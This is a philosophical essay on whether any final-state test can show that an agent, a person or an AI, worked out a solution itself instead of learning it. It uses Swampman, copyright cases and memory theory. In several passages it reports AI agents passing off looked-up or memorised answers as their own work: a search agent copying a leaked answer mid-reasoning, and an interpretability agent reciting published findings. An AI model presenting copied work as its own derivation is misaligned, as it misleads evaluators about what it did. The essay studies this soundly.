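# Can a test show that an agent worked out a solution itself? The argument from identical end states

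## Solving a problem and learning its solution

A person who has the solution to a problem may have worked it out or learned it from someone who already had it. According to the argument from identical end states, no later test of that person can settle which happened, because the difference lies in the past and a test can examine only the person's present state. The argument applies to any agent that can both reason and read, so it covers artificial agents as well as people.

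### Ada and Ben

Suppose Ada has never seen the theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². She adds 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, gets 4, 9 and 16, and wonders why the sums are all squares. So she arranges counters in a square with *n* on each side. To make the sides one counter longer, she adds one counter to the end of each row, one to the end of each column, and one in the empty corner. That takes 2*n* + 1 counters, which is the next odd number. If she starts with one counter and adds each following odd number in turn, each addition makes the next square, so the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

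Ben finds the same proof in a book. He studies it until he can do everything with it that Ada can. Both can draw the picture, explain it to a child and spot a flawed version. Asked for the sum 7 + 9 + 11, both see that the first six odd numbers add up to 36 and the first three to 9, and subtract to get 27. Asked why 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 equals 64, both think of a cube that grows by adding shells, just as the square grew by adding borders.

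Ada originated the solution, but Ben did not. *Origination* means producing a solution by one's own reasoning, without taking it from a source that already had it. A person can originate a solution that others found earlier. Greek mathematicians knew this theorem more than two thousand years before Ada, but she still originated the solution because she did not learn it from them.

*Understanding* is the present ability to explain, check, adapt and apply a solution, however one acquired it. Ada and Ben have it equally. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, define understanding of algorithms in this way, with five levels. At the first level, the solver gets simple cases right. At the second, the solver can show each step; at the third, write out the general procedure; at the fourth, explain it or construct examples with a required property; and at the fifth, reason about altered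 versions of it. Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could manage the first three. They put the same questions to students and to several versions of GPT. The scale does not depend on where the solver got the algorithm, nor should it if understanding is a present ability, and Ben, by stipulation, would reach the top level.

Origination is also separate from the way a solver produces answers today. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, return to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same basic machinery. Suppose a child asks Ada and Ben why the odd numbers make squares, and each of them pictures the counters and describes the picture. They could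 be strongly equivalent even though one of them found the proof and the other read it.

A *final-state test* is any procedure whose result depends only on the agent's state at the time of testing, the tester's choices, and chance. An oral examination of Ben is a final-state test, however long and clever, and so is a perfect scan of Ben's brain, but a check of Ben's library loans is not. To *certify* a claim is to establish it to a stated standard, either with certainty or within a known error rate. For example, an examiner might promise to credit the discovery to at most one in twenty of the people who only studied the proof. This is a much weaker promise than never being wrong, so it matters which one is meant.

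### A goal that looking things up would satisfy

Suppose a designer gives an AI agent the goal "produce a correct proof". The agent meets this goal equally well whether it reasons its way to a proof or copies one from the web, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it or how.

Mathematicians have run into this difficulty with the problems of Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand of them in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom keeps a public catalogue that labels many of them "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the label roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

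In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 of these "open" problems. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of its candidate solutions. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and another 50 correct only on a reading of the problem that Erdős cannot have intended. The remaining 13 all meet the goal "produce a correct solution". For five of these, Aletheia had found a solution already in print. For four more, it had written out a correct solution of its own, and people later found one in the literature. Only the last four looked new, and two of those solved only part of their problem.

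The team's longest and hardest work came at the end, when it checked whether solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question. During that search the count of new solutions fell from nine to four. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts how a search of this kind traced Erdős Problem 397 to a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia's logs showed no direct copying in the four rediscoveries, but Feng and colleagues grant that the model might have reproduced a solution it absorbed during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, cannot detect this, because a copied proof passes as easily as an original one.

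Something similar happens with examination questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave medical questions to agents that can search the web. In MedMCQA, an older public question set, the main agent they studied came upon a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Where it had done so it was right 97.5% of the time, against 84.4% where its searches had turned up sites linked to the question set but neither the question's text nor its answer. In one run that they reproduce, the agent was partway through its own reasoning when it opened a page with the answer, and it dropped the reasoning and gave that answer. (The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, so not all of the gap need come from the leak.)

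AI agents have now solved open problems, so we can no longer avoid the difficulty by assuming that they always look solutions up. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a trial on 68 open conjectures, chosen in advance, in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, with a formally verified proof for each. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI had already released Astra's results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with computer-checked certificates. When such an agent gives a correct proof, it may have worked the proof out or looked it up.

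A designer who wants the agent to do the reasoning has to ask for it, for example with "work out a proof yourself". She may want to measure the agent's ability or give credit where it is due, or she may think that how the work is done is part of what makes it worth doing. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* takes a similar view to the last. It says a sound aim is to "promote x x-ingly", so that a mathematician advances mathematics by doing mathematics well, with no sharp line between the means and the end. An agent with such an aim would have little use for a proof it had merely fetched. The designer's instruction is still stricter than the essay's formula, which does not forbid reading other people's work, as good mathematicians often do.

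Having set the stricter goal, she needs to know whether the agent met it. In practice people have tended to rely on other evidence, though the obvious check is to question the agent afterwards, as an examiner questions a student about a thesis. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how a proof by two AI systems came to count as the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. At one point some participants in the online discussion thought that the final version rested on a human's observation. Kevin Barreto, who had operated the systems, said that it did not, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for this. Another participant searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none. The paper does not mention anyone examining the systems themselves.

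A case from biology is less settled. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's model with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher responded that his team had been sharing matching work with Claude. His objection is also about what information had reached the model beforehand.

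### Studying and deriving in a language model

Applying the case of Ada and Ben to machines requires some background on how a language model learns. The model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Two copies with the same weights give the same probabilities for the same text.

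Training proceeds in small steps. At each one the training program draws a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L_B$ is the error on the batch *B*, $\nabla L_B$ is how steeply that error rises or falls as each weight changes, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. With text, the usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. Suppose the book has "the total is *n* squared", and the model gave "squared" a probability of 0.2. The error there is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the step raises the probability to 0.25, the error drops to about 1.39. The program then draws another batch and repeats the process.

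Training on written solutions is roughly Ben's way of learning, and most of a model's early training is of this kind. Richardson and colleagues point out that the material consists of finished products, such as papers and published code, and that most of the false starts behind them are missing because people rarely write them down.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, is closer to Ada's way. The model writes its own attempt at a problem, a checker scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The step after a right answer then has the same form as the one above, with the model's own attempt in place of the book's text. The likeness to Ada is loose, because a model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first rewarded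 attempt, and that text may have included the solution.

The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever an agent picks up during a task goes into its *context window*, the text the model can take into account at once, which serves as its working memory. Wang and colleagues describe a search agent that starts from the question, writes a thought, takes an action such as opening a web page, adds what it observes to the context, and bases its next thought on everything so far. Reid and Vempala assume that any solver that can understand an algorithm has a long-term memory and a limited working memory, and the weights and the context window fit those two roles well enough.

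An agent can therefore be in Ben's position in two ways. Training on text that contained the proof may have changed its weights, or the agent may have just opened a page and have the proof in its context. An agent in Ada's position can derive a proof entirely within its context, with no change to its weights. If its operator then clears the context, nothing of the derivation remains in the agent.

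### The argument and the main reply

The argument takes four sentences.

1. Whether an agent worked out a solution itself is a fact about its past.
2. A final-state test reaches only what the agent is now.
3. An agent that derived the solution and an agent that studied it can end in the same state.
4. Therefore no final-state test can certify that an agent worked out the solution itself.

The main reply is that real learners, human or artificial, do not end in the same state, because deriving a solution changes the learner differently from studying it. A test that detects those differences can distinguish between the two, at least with a known error rate.

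Richardson and colleagues would probably side with the reply. They hold that people become able to prove theorems by trying, failing and revising, and that reading completed proofs is no substitute, so they would expect a real Ben to fall short of Ada somewhere. The Ben described above matches Ada only by stipulation, which does not show that such learners exist or are common. The mere possibility of one is enough to deny the designer certainty, but if she would accept a known error rate, it matters how often the people and machines that study a proof end up like him.

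## First premise: origination is a fact about the past

The argument's first premise is that origination is a *historical property*, one that depends on how a thing came about, so exact duplicates can differ in it. Being a mosquito bite is a simple example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) points out that a surgeon's mark matching a real bite in every detail still would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it.

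Many conditions have past causes without being historical in this sense. Radiation can give a person cancer, but the cancer is a present condition of the body, and an exact duplicate of the patient would have it too. Understanding is also a present condition, since a duplicate of Ben could do everything with the proof that Ben can. Origination is historical, like the bite, because a duplicate of the person who worked out the proof would not have worked it out.

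In *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, Leclerc (2005) uses a stricter notion from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A property is "rooted outside" the time at which a thing has it if anything that has the property at that time must also exist at some earlier or later time. Being divorced is an example, since nobody can be divorced in the first moment of their existence. Origination is rooted in the past, because to have worked out the proof, Ada must have existed while she was working on it.

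Exact duplicates can therefore differ in origination. If an exact duplicate of Ada came into existence just after she finished the proof, Ada would have worked it out but the duplicate could not have, because it did not exist until then. Existing earlier is not enough to have worked out the proof, since Ben also existed earlier but spent the time reading.

### Swampman

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 description of a duplicate of this kind. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman nevertheless recognises no one, means nothing by its words and has no thoughts.

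Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, separates two claims about Swampman. The first, which he calls "entirely uncontroversial", is that Swampman does not recognise Davidson's friends or remember anything from before the lightning, since recognising and remembering require earlier contact. The second, much bigger claim is that Swampman has no thoughts at all. Davidson's reason for the second claim was that Swampman never learned a word such as "house" in a setting that would give it a meaning. Ludwig replies that if learning a word is just whatever process leaves people disposed to use it as they do, Swampman is no worse off than the rest of us. He also finds it coherent to imagine that he came into existence a moment ago with all his present thoughts, and concludes that whether a duplicate would think is an empirical question.

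Millikan sides with Davidson, though for a different reason. She holds that thinking is an activity with a purpose, and that brains get their purposes from a history of natural selection. Swampman's brain has no such history (he "has no CV", she writes), so thinking is not its purpose. Philosophers are also divided on the wider question of whether what people think depends partly on their relations to the world outside them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51.1% of the analytic philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that it does, and 20% preferred the opposite view.

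Suppose that the lightning makes a Swamp-Ada just after Ada finishes her proof. Swamp-Ada draws the square of counters, gives 27 as the sum of 7, 9 and 11, and seems to remember working it out. Ludwig and Millikan could disagree about whether she is thinking, but neither has any reason to say that she derived the proof. Deriving it took Ada time and consisted of particular events, such as adding 1 + 3 + 5 and wondering about the result, and Swamp-Ada did not exist when they happened. Origination therefore belongs with remembering, on the uncontroversial side of Ludwig's division.

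If Davidson and Millikan are right, Swamp-Ada cannot explain the proof either, because the sounds she makes mean nothing. Understanding would then depend on history too, and a final-state test could not certify it either. The argument about origination does not depend on a claim this strong.

Swamp-Ada neither studied the proof nor derived it. Her case shows that an agent can have a solution it neither copied nor originated, but it is not evidence that someone who *studies* a proof can end up in the same state as someone who derives it. Nothing prevents her from originating things later, either. Leclerc mentions that Davidson himself thought Swampman only needed time. If Swamp-Ada can think at all, she could originate a new theorem within the hour.

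### Two poets and one poem

Copyright law has a less fantastic example. *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) concerned a publisher that had copied another's telephone listings. To explain what "original" means in copyright, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined two poets who know nothing of each other and happen to write identical poems. "Neither work is novel, yet both are original", because each poet created the poem independently. If a third poet copied one of these poems, the copy would not be original, though no reader could tell it from the other two.

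The example shows that originality depends on how someone produced a work, not on who produced it first. The poems are identical, but the memories of the people who wrote them down may differ. One poet may remember a rhyme she threw away, and the copyist may remember the page he copied from. So the example shows that inspecting a finished proof cannot reveal where it came from, but it leaves open what one might learn by questioning the prover. A court can also consider evidence besides the work and the person's answers, such as whether the copyist had ever seen the first poem.

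The Court's idea of originality differs from origination in two ways. First, it requires a minimum of creativity. The directory failed because its publisher, though it had collected the listings itself, had only put names in alphabetical order, which is not creative. Origination has no such requirement, and a child who finds 7 + 9 + 11 by plodding addition has worked it out. Second, the Court said that a person who discovers a fact is not its "originator", since census takers, for example, do not create the population figures they report. Ada is not the originator of her theorem in that sense, because she did not make the odd numbers add up to squares, but she worked out why they do, which is enough for origination.

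Margaret Boden, who wrote about creativity in people and computers, called an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who comes up with it, and *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. Ada's proof is only psychologically creative. Ben's proof was also new to him when he read it, but he did not come up with it. Historical creativity depends on what everyone else has done, so Aletheia's four Erdős rediscoveries lack it, but the agent may still have originated them.

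### What counts as taking it from a source

Everyone who solves a problem relies on things they learned from others. Ada learned to count, to add and to call 9 a square number from other people, some of whom may have known the theorem. She can still have worked out the proof herself, because lessons in arithmetic do not contain it. But it is not always obvious where the solution begins. If a textbook shows that enlarging a square from *n* counters on each side to *n* + 1 takes 2*n* + 1 more counters, and stops there, Ada has very little left to work out.

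It helps to give credit step by step. Suppose a friend who knows the proof tells Ada, "Try making squares." She works out for herself how many counters each new border needs, and sees that it is always the next odd number. She has originated the counting but not the idea of laying the counters out in a square. Origination therefore comes in degrees. The length of a hint is a poor guide to how much of the solution it reveals. The friend's three words may have supplied the only hard step, and an hour's lecture on the history of odd numbers might supply nothing.

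Asking whether the agent would have reached the solution without the source is not a reliable way to tell whether a debt to that source defeats origination. The test gives the right result for Ben, who presumably would not have reached the solution without his source. But in other cases it treats a debt as defeating origination when it does not, or fails to when it does.

The search agent that dropped its own reasoning when it opened a page with the answer might otherwise have got there by itself a minute later. In that case, the test would credit it with working out the answer, although it took the answer from the page. The test could also deny credit wrongly. If a teacher who knows the theorem asks Ada why the sums are all squares and says nothing else, Ada may find a proof entirely by her own reasoning. But if she would never have thought about the question without the teacher, the test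 would not credit her with the proof.

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher addressed the first difficulty in their 1966 paper "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009) explain in *Extended and Constructive Remembering* that Martin and Deutscher call a condition *operative* if it played a part in producing a result, even if another method would have produced the same result at the same time. The web page was operative in producing the search agent's answer, whatever the agent might have done without it. This resolves the search agent's case but not the teacher's, because the teacher's question was also operative in producing Ada's proof.

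A better question is what would have happened if the source had held a *different* solution. In another proof of Ada's theorem, we write the first *n* odd numbers in a row, then write them again underneath in reverse order. Each column adds up to 2*n* and there are *n* columns, so the two rows together come to 2*n*² and one row to *n*². If Ben's book had given this proof, Ben would have learned it. If the teacher had known only this proof, she would have asked the same question, and Ada would still have ended up moving counters around. But if the friend who gave the hint had known only this proof, she would have said, "Try writing them backwards underneath," and Ada's proof would have changed accordingly.

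So the more an agent's step depends on which step the source contained, the less the agent originated it. The rule works less well when a problem has only one natural solution, because it is then hard to say what a different source would have contained. The rule defines origination, but an examiner could not use it to check Ada's work afterwards, since it concerns what would have happened while she was working.

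### Remembering and relearning

The closest worked-out parallel is Martin and Deutscher's theory of memory. On their theory, a person remembers an event only if she observed it when it happened, she now represents it accurately enough, and her experience of it helped produce a state in her that now helps produce the representation.

They needed more than this because of cases like Kent's. Kent is in an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then repeats what Kent had told him, and Kent eventually forgets this conversation but keeps the information. Kent was at the first accident, his account of it is accurate, and his experience helped cause that account by way of Gray. Even so, he seems to have *relearned* what happened rather than remembered it. According to Martin and Deutscher, Kent lacks a *memory trace*, a state that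 the original experience left in him, that has lasted ever since and that now helps produce what he says.

Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, explain how this leaves room for prompting. A person can get a great deal of outside help and still remember, as long as the memory trace plays its causal role. As with hints, what matters is the role of the help, not the amount. Martin and Deutscher also imagined a student who burns chemistry formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The causal chain from his reading the chemistry book to his answers stays within his body, yet he does not remember what was in the book; he can reproduce only what he put on his palm.

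Michaelian and Robins add that remembering and relearning might produce exactly similar representations, distinguishable only by when and how the person acquired them. This is nearly the first premise, applied to memory. Elsewhere, Robins compares the difference to that between a perfect exam earned by studying and one produced with a notecard up the sleeve. Studying is the right history in her example, but it is the wrong one for Ben, who studied, when the question is origination. Both cases are decided by history, although the question determines which history is the right one.

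Recent work challenges the idea that memory traces can distinguish remembering from relearning. Martin and Deutscher assumed that each memory trace comes from a single event. Many researchers now think that a trace is a pattern of connections shaped by many experiences, so that one pattern of colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner might help someone recall both a conference and a summer school. If so, hearing about an event can shape the same pattern as living through it. Álvarez argues in *Remembering and relearning* that, on this view, some relearning may *be* remembering, and that only intuition supports distinguishing the two. Returning to the requirement of an unbroken chain of causes does not obviously help, since Robins (2016) argues in *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory* that it is too weak to exclude relearning and too strong to allow prompting.

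Some philosophers have responded by dropping the causal requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes a simulation theory on which remembering is imagining a past event accurately, by a reliable process, whether or not the experience of the event contributed anything. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, keeps the requirement but accepts that one memory trace can come from several events. He argues that remembering also draws on other information and cues, so an experience can make the right sort of difference to a later memory even if it shares its trace with other experiences.

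Part of this objection is harmless for origination. It targets a feature of the brain that was supposed to distinguish two histories. Gray did tell Kent about the accident, and that is true even if nothing in Kent's brain reveals it. Origination is likewise defined by what happened, whether or not it left a lasting mark. Shared traces would make origination harder to detect, which if anything helps the argument.

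Language models are a harder case, because a vast number of experiences shape a single store, the model's weights. Suppose a model read Ada's proof once in training, among millions of other pages about arithmetic, and now writes it out. Perhaps that page made the model slightly more likely to use the counters, and the rest of the influence came from the other pages. If the page had contained the second proof instead, the model would then have been slightly less likely to produce the first. The proof's dependence on the page is a matter of degree, so there may be no sharp answer to whether the model originated the proof. The first premise survives, because a vague fact about the past is still a fact about the past. But the history may not settle a designer's yes-or-no question.

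### A forgotten answer and a copied agent

Suppose Ben read the proof when he was twelve and forgot it. At thirty, he works it out while sliding coins around in a meeting. If the earlier reading played no part, he originated the proof, because his own reasoning produced it. If a faint memory led him to make squares with the coins, that step came from the book, even if he sincerely believes the idea was his own, as people sometimes do.

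Kent cannot claim to remember the accident because no trace of the experience survived in him. Conversely, Ben can claim to have worked out the proof himself only if no trace of his reading survived. An agent can therefore originate a solution it has already met. For example, a model may have had a proof in its training data and still have worked it out, if the text left nothing in the model that helped.

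Now suppose Ada is a computer program. She derives the proof, and her operator trains her on her own successful attempt, then copies her weights to a second machine. Unlike Swamp-Ada, the copy is in its present state *because* Ada derived the proof. Whether the copy worked out the proof itself depends on whether it is the same agent as Ada. If it is, as a person is the same after a night's sleep, it inherits her history. If it is a new agent, it received the solution from a source that already had it, and is in much the same position as Ben.

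Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures that can remember only while connected to factory-made metal boxes. Sutton and Windhorst discuss the case because it suggests that the chain of causes in remembering need not stay inside a body. If that is right, Ada should keep her history when she is moved to new hardware. But this does not settle whether there is one Ada or two once both machines are running.

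People tend to treat copies as one agent. They say that a model solved a problem, although the same weights may be running on thousands of machines, only one of which did the reasoning. This is reasonable for crediting the model, but less so for finding out whether the particular copy being tested did the work, so the test's designer has to say which agent she means.

Whichever she chooses, she can't decide from the weights alone. Suppose someone else trained a network on Ben's book, and by coincidence it ended up with exactly the same weights as Ada. Nobody would say that it had inherited Ada's derivation. The real copy has at least some claim to have inherited it, and the two differ only in where their weights came from.

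### Is origination really a present skill?

Someone might object that this gives the past too much weight. When we call a person an original thinker, we usually mean that she *can* work things out. On this view, an agent has originated a solution if it now has the skill to find solutions of that kind, and an examiner could test for origination by setting new problems.

Even this may depend on history. Leclerc holds that an ability is an acquired capacity, so an agent must have existed earlier to acquire it. On his view, Swamp-Ada would have no skills at all. The objector has to use "skill" in a weaker sense, to mean whatever an agent is now disposed to do, however it came to be that way.

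Anyone is free to use the word "originate" for the skill, but whether the agent could have worked out the solution and whether it did would still be two questions, and they can have different answers. Millikan recalls William James's story of some campers who argued over whether one of them had "gone around" a squirrel. The camper had circled its tree, passing north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never got behind it because it kept turning to face them. People who circle something usually get behind it too, so they had never had to choose which of the two "going around" meant. Skill and origination also usually go together, so the distinction between them may look like a quarrel about words.

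The redefinition would credit a first-rate mathematician with working out a proof that she looked up, as long as she could have found it herself. Anyone talented enough to produce a piece of work could then never be guilty of plagiarizing it. The redefinition would also take away credit that people have earned. If Ada worked out a proof when she was young but can no longer follow it at ninety, the redefinition would imply that she didn't work it out, even though she did.

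An agent told to "work out a proof yourself" has not followed the instruction if it looked the proof up, even if it could have worked it out. Skill may still be the right thing to ask about for someone who wants to know what an agent can do. But an examiner can't now check whether Ben could have found this particular proof, because he already has it. She can only give him other problems, and even if he solves them all, he may have got this proof from a book.

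## Second premise: a test reaches only the agent's present state

Suppose an examiner questions Ada on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, having never seen either of them work on the proof. She may ask anything, for as long as she likes. The past affects what she finds, since Ben answers as he does partly because of what he once read. But according to the second premise, it does so only through the state in which it has left the person she is questioning.

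Let *H* be the agent's history, *S* its state when the test begins, and *R* the result. Then for any fixed method of testing,

$$P(R \mid S, H) = P(R \mid S)$$

If the examiner knew the agent's exact state, learning its history would not change the probability of any result of a final-state test. This follows from the definition of such a test, so the premise depends on whether the tests an examiner would use fit that definition.

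### What the examiner can ask

The easiest test is to ask the agent for the proof. A correct answer shows that the agent now remembers the proof or can rebuild it. Ada may have rehearsed hers so often that she recites it, while Ben may have forgotten the book's wording and have to rebuild the proof from the picture.

Asking for the reason behind each step is more demanding, because someone who has only memorised the words may not know why a border takes 2*n* + 1 counters. But people and machines can learn reasons from a book too. In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models for the key idea behind each of 182 hard mathematics problems, meaning the observation that explains why a solution works. Given only the problem, GPT-5.4 gave the key idea for 82% of them and the weaker Qwen3.6-27B for 25%. Given a correct solution as well, the two models gave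 it for 100% and 92%. So the fact that Qwen can explain the key idea of a proof is no reason to think that Qwen found it.

The examiner might change the problem and ask for the sum of the first *n* even numbers, which is *n*(*n* + 1). One way to get this is to notice that each even number is one more than an odd number, so the total is *n*² + *n*. Another is to start with two counters in a row, add four to make a 2 by 3 rectangle, add six to make a 3 by 4 rectangle, and so on. Ada and Ben can both do this, and Ben is really reasoning when he does. Xing and colleagues found something similar with Qwen, which got 79% of problems right when they gave it the key idea and 53% when they didn't. The model did the remaining work itself, but it had not found the idea.

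The premise also holds for an oral examination, which takes time and lets the examiner follow up on anything suspicious. A longer examination can reveal more of the state Ben was in at the start, but nothing beyond it. His first answer depends on that state, the question, and chance. Hearing the question and answering it changes his state a little, in a way that depends on the same three things. His second answer depends on this new state, the second question, and chance, and so on to the end. If Ada began in the same state and the examiner used the same method, every possible conversation would be as likely with Ada as with Ben.

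If the agent is a neural network, the examiner can also read its weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. She can replace some activations with others and see how the output changes. These methods show how the network works now.

A language model's next-word predictions depend only on its weights and the words it is reading, even when they seem to reveal who wrote those words. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five language models answer the same twenty prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers than another model's. If another model had happened to write the same answer, the first model's confidence when reading it would have been the same.

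### Asking about the dead ends

The examiner could also ask Ada what she tried before she thought of squares. Ada might say that she spent ten minutes arranging the counters in triangles. Her answer is about the past, but she can only report what she now remembers or believes. If she has forgotten the triangles, she can't mention them.

It is easier to separate what happened from what is remembered in a language model than in a person, because experimenters can change the model's stored state without changing its history. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the opening words of its answer. In one case, they asked it to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting. The model chose a food, wrote about it, and correctly reported that the opening was its own.

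The experimenters then replaced the model's stored internal representation of the question with the one a question about haggis would have produced. They could do this after the model had finished its answer. The food it had chosen no longer fitted the question it seemed to have received, and it reported that someone else had written the opening. They got false reports like this in all eight topics they tried, although the timing of the replacement mattered in some.

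The trick also worked in reverse. In the five topics where the model reliably detected that the experimenters had written the opening words, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that they had. Replacing the stored question with one that fitted those words cut the probability to 0.16 in one topic and below 0.01 in the other four. The model's report changed even though the experimenters had written the words in both cases.

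*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.1. The experimenters forced the model to answer with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If they had added a representation of that word to its earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the representation during the later question instead did not have this effect.

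The experimenters had to tamper with the models to get false reports about their past, so these experiments do not show that such reports are usually wrong. Ada's story about the triangles may be excellent evidence, if people who derive proofs tend to have such memories and people who read them do not. Her memory would then be a trace, a feature of her present state that is more likely after one history than after the other. Under the second premise, the examiner can still learn about the past from traces in Ada, but cannot learn about it from her in any other way.

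### Same output, same process, same past

Someone comparing Ada with Ben might ask whether they give the same answers, whether they now work in the same way, or whether they got the proof in the same way. These questions are easy to confuse.

In Pylyshyn's sense, two solvers are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and basic machinery. Richardson and colleagues consider the stronger requirement too much to ask when comparing a brain with a computer. They call it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for something looser. By their definition, two solvers are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, such as trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty, and changing course when the material resists. Richardson and colleagues propose looking for these features by watching a solver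 at work. For example, a tester could pose a problem with too little information to solve it and see whether the solver notices.

Two systems giving the same answers is poor evidence that they use the same process. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments, predicts people's choices well, and some have taken this as a sign that it thinks as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call that inference the "ascription fallacy", because many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. On one standard decision task, they found that language models without Centaur's training fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did after only looking up how the task worked.

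Watching the solver at work does much better. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents thirty tasks, each lasting less than a minute. They kept data from 97 people and collected 50 runs from each of three agents, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people and agents used the same web pages. The agents scored about as well as the people on 13 of the tasks.

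Rmus and colleagues also recorded how solvers worked on each task, such as whether players in a card game stayed with a deck after winning, or the order of clicks in an image puzzle. They then trained a classifier to tell people from agents and measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 when the classifier was given only the scores and 0.88 when it was given the records of how the solvers had worked.

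An examiner could time Ada's and Ben's answers and note what they draw first, but this would show her only how they work on the day of the examination. Suppose that by then Ada remembers the formula *n*², while Ben, who distrusts his memory, rebuilds the square each time. Ben's behaviour would look more like working something out, although Ada originated the proof. To see how Ada found it, the examiner would need a recording from the day she did, which would be evidence about the past and not a test of Ada.

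Rmus and colleagues also trained language models to imitate how people work on three of the tasks. When the training targeted the features that the classifier used, the classifier labelled 66% of the models' runs as human on average, and 90.5% for the largest model. People don't learn a card game through a training program that pushes their habits towards the human average, so a very different past had produced a similar process, at least on those features. The average fell to 39% on features that the training had left out, and to 20% on tasks other than the one a model had trained on. A tester who measured more features would therefore have caught most of these imitations, but by detecting a difference in the models' present process rather than in their past.

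### An agent that already knew the findings

All three questions came up in one study of AI research agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to investigate how small parts of other language models work. It studied, for example, the components that let a model finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent formed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas. On six tasks, its conclusions agreed fairly well with those human researchers had already published.

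Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to say, without running any experiments, what it knew about the Mary-and-John case. Claude listed the components and the role of each. It could not search the web, so it must have learned them in training. Agreement with the published findings therefore could not show that the agent had worked them out.

Nothing the agent did had revealed this. It had not said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its conclusions were not fully correct. The agent could recite the answer, yet its work contained the same mistakes and fresh wording that a teacher might take as signs that Ben did his homework himself.

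Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was using its experiments at all by rerunning it with more and more randomly shuffled data mixed into the results. An agent that was only reciting from memory would have done as well as before. The agent did much worse once shuffled data made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so memory alone could not explain its performance. With less shuffled data it did about as well as before, either because it was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern.

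Corrupting the evidence is a good way to find out what an agent's reasoning depends on, and it reveals more than the agent's conclusions do. But the experimenter has to be present while the agent works or be able to rerun it from the same starting point. An examiner who meets Ada after she has finished the proof cannot go back and take away her counters to see whether she still finds it.

### Understanding is easier to test

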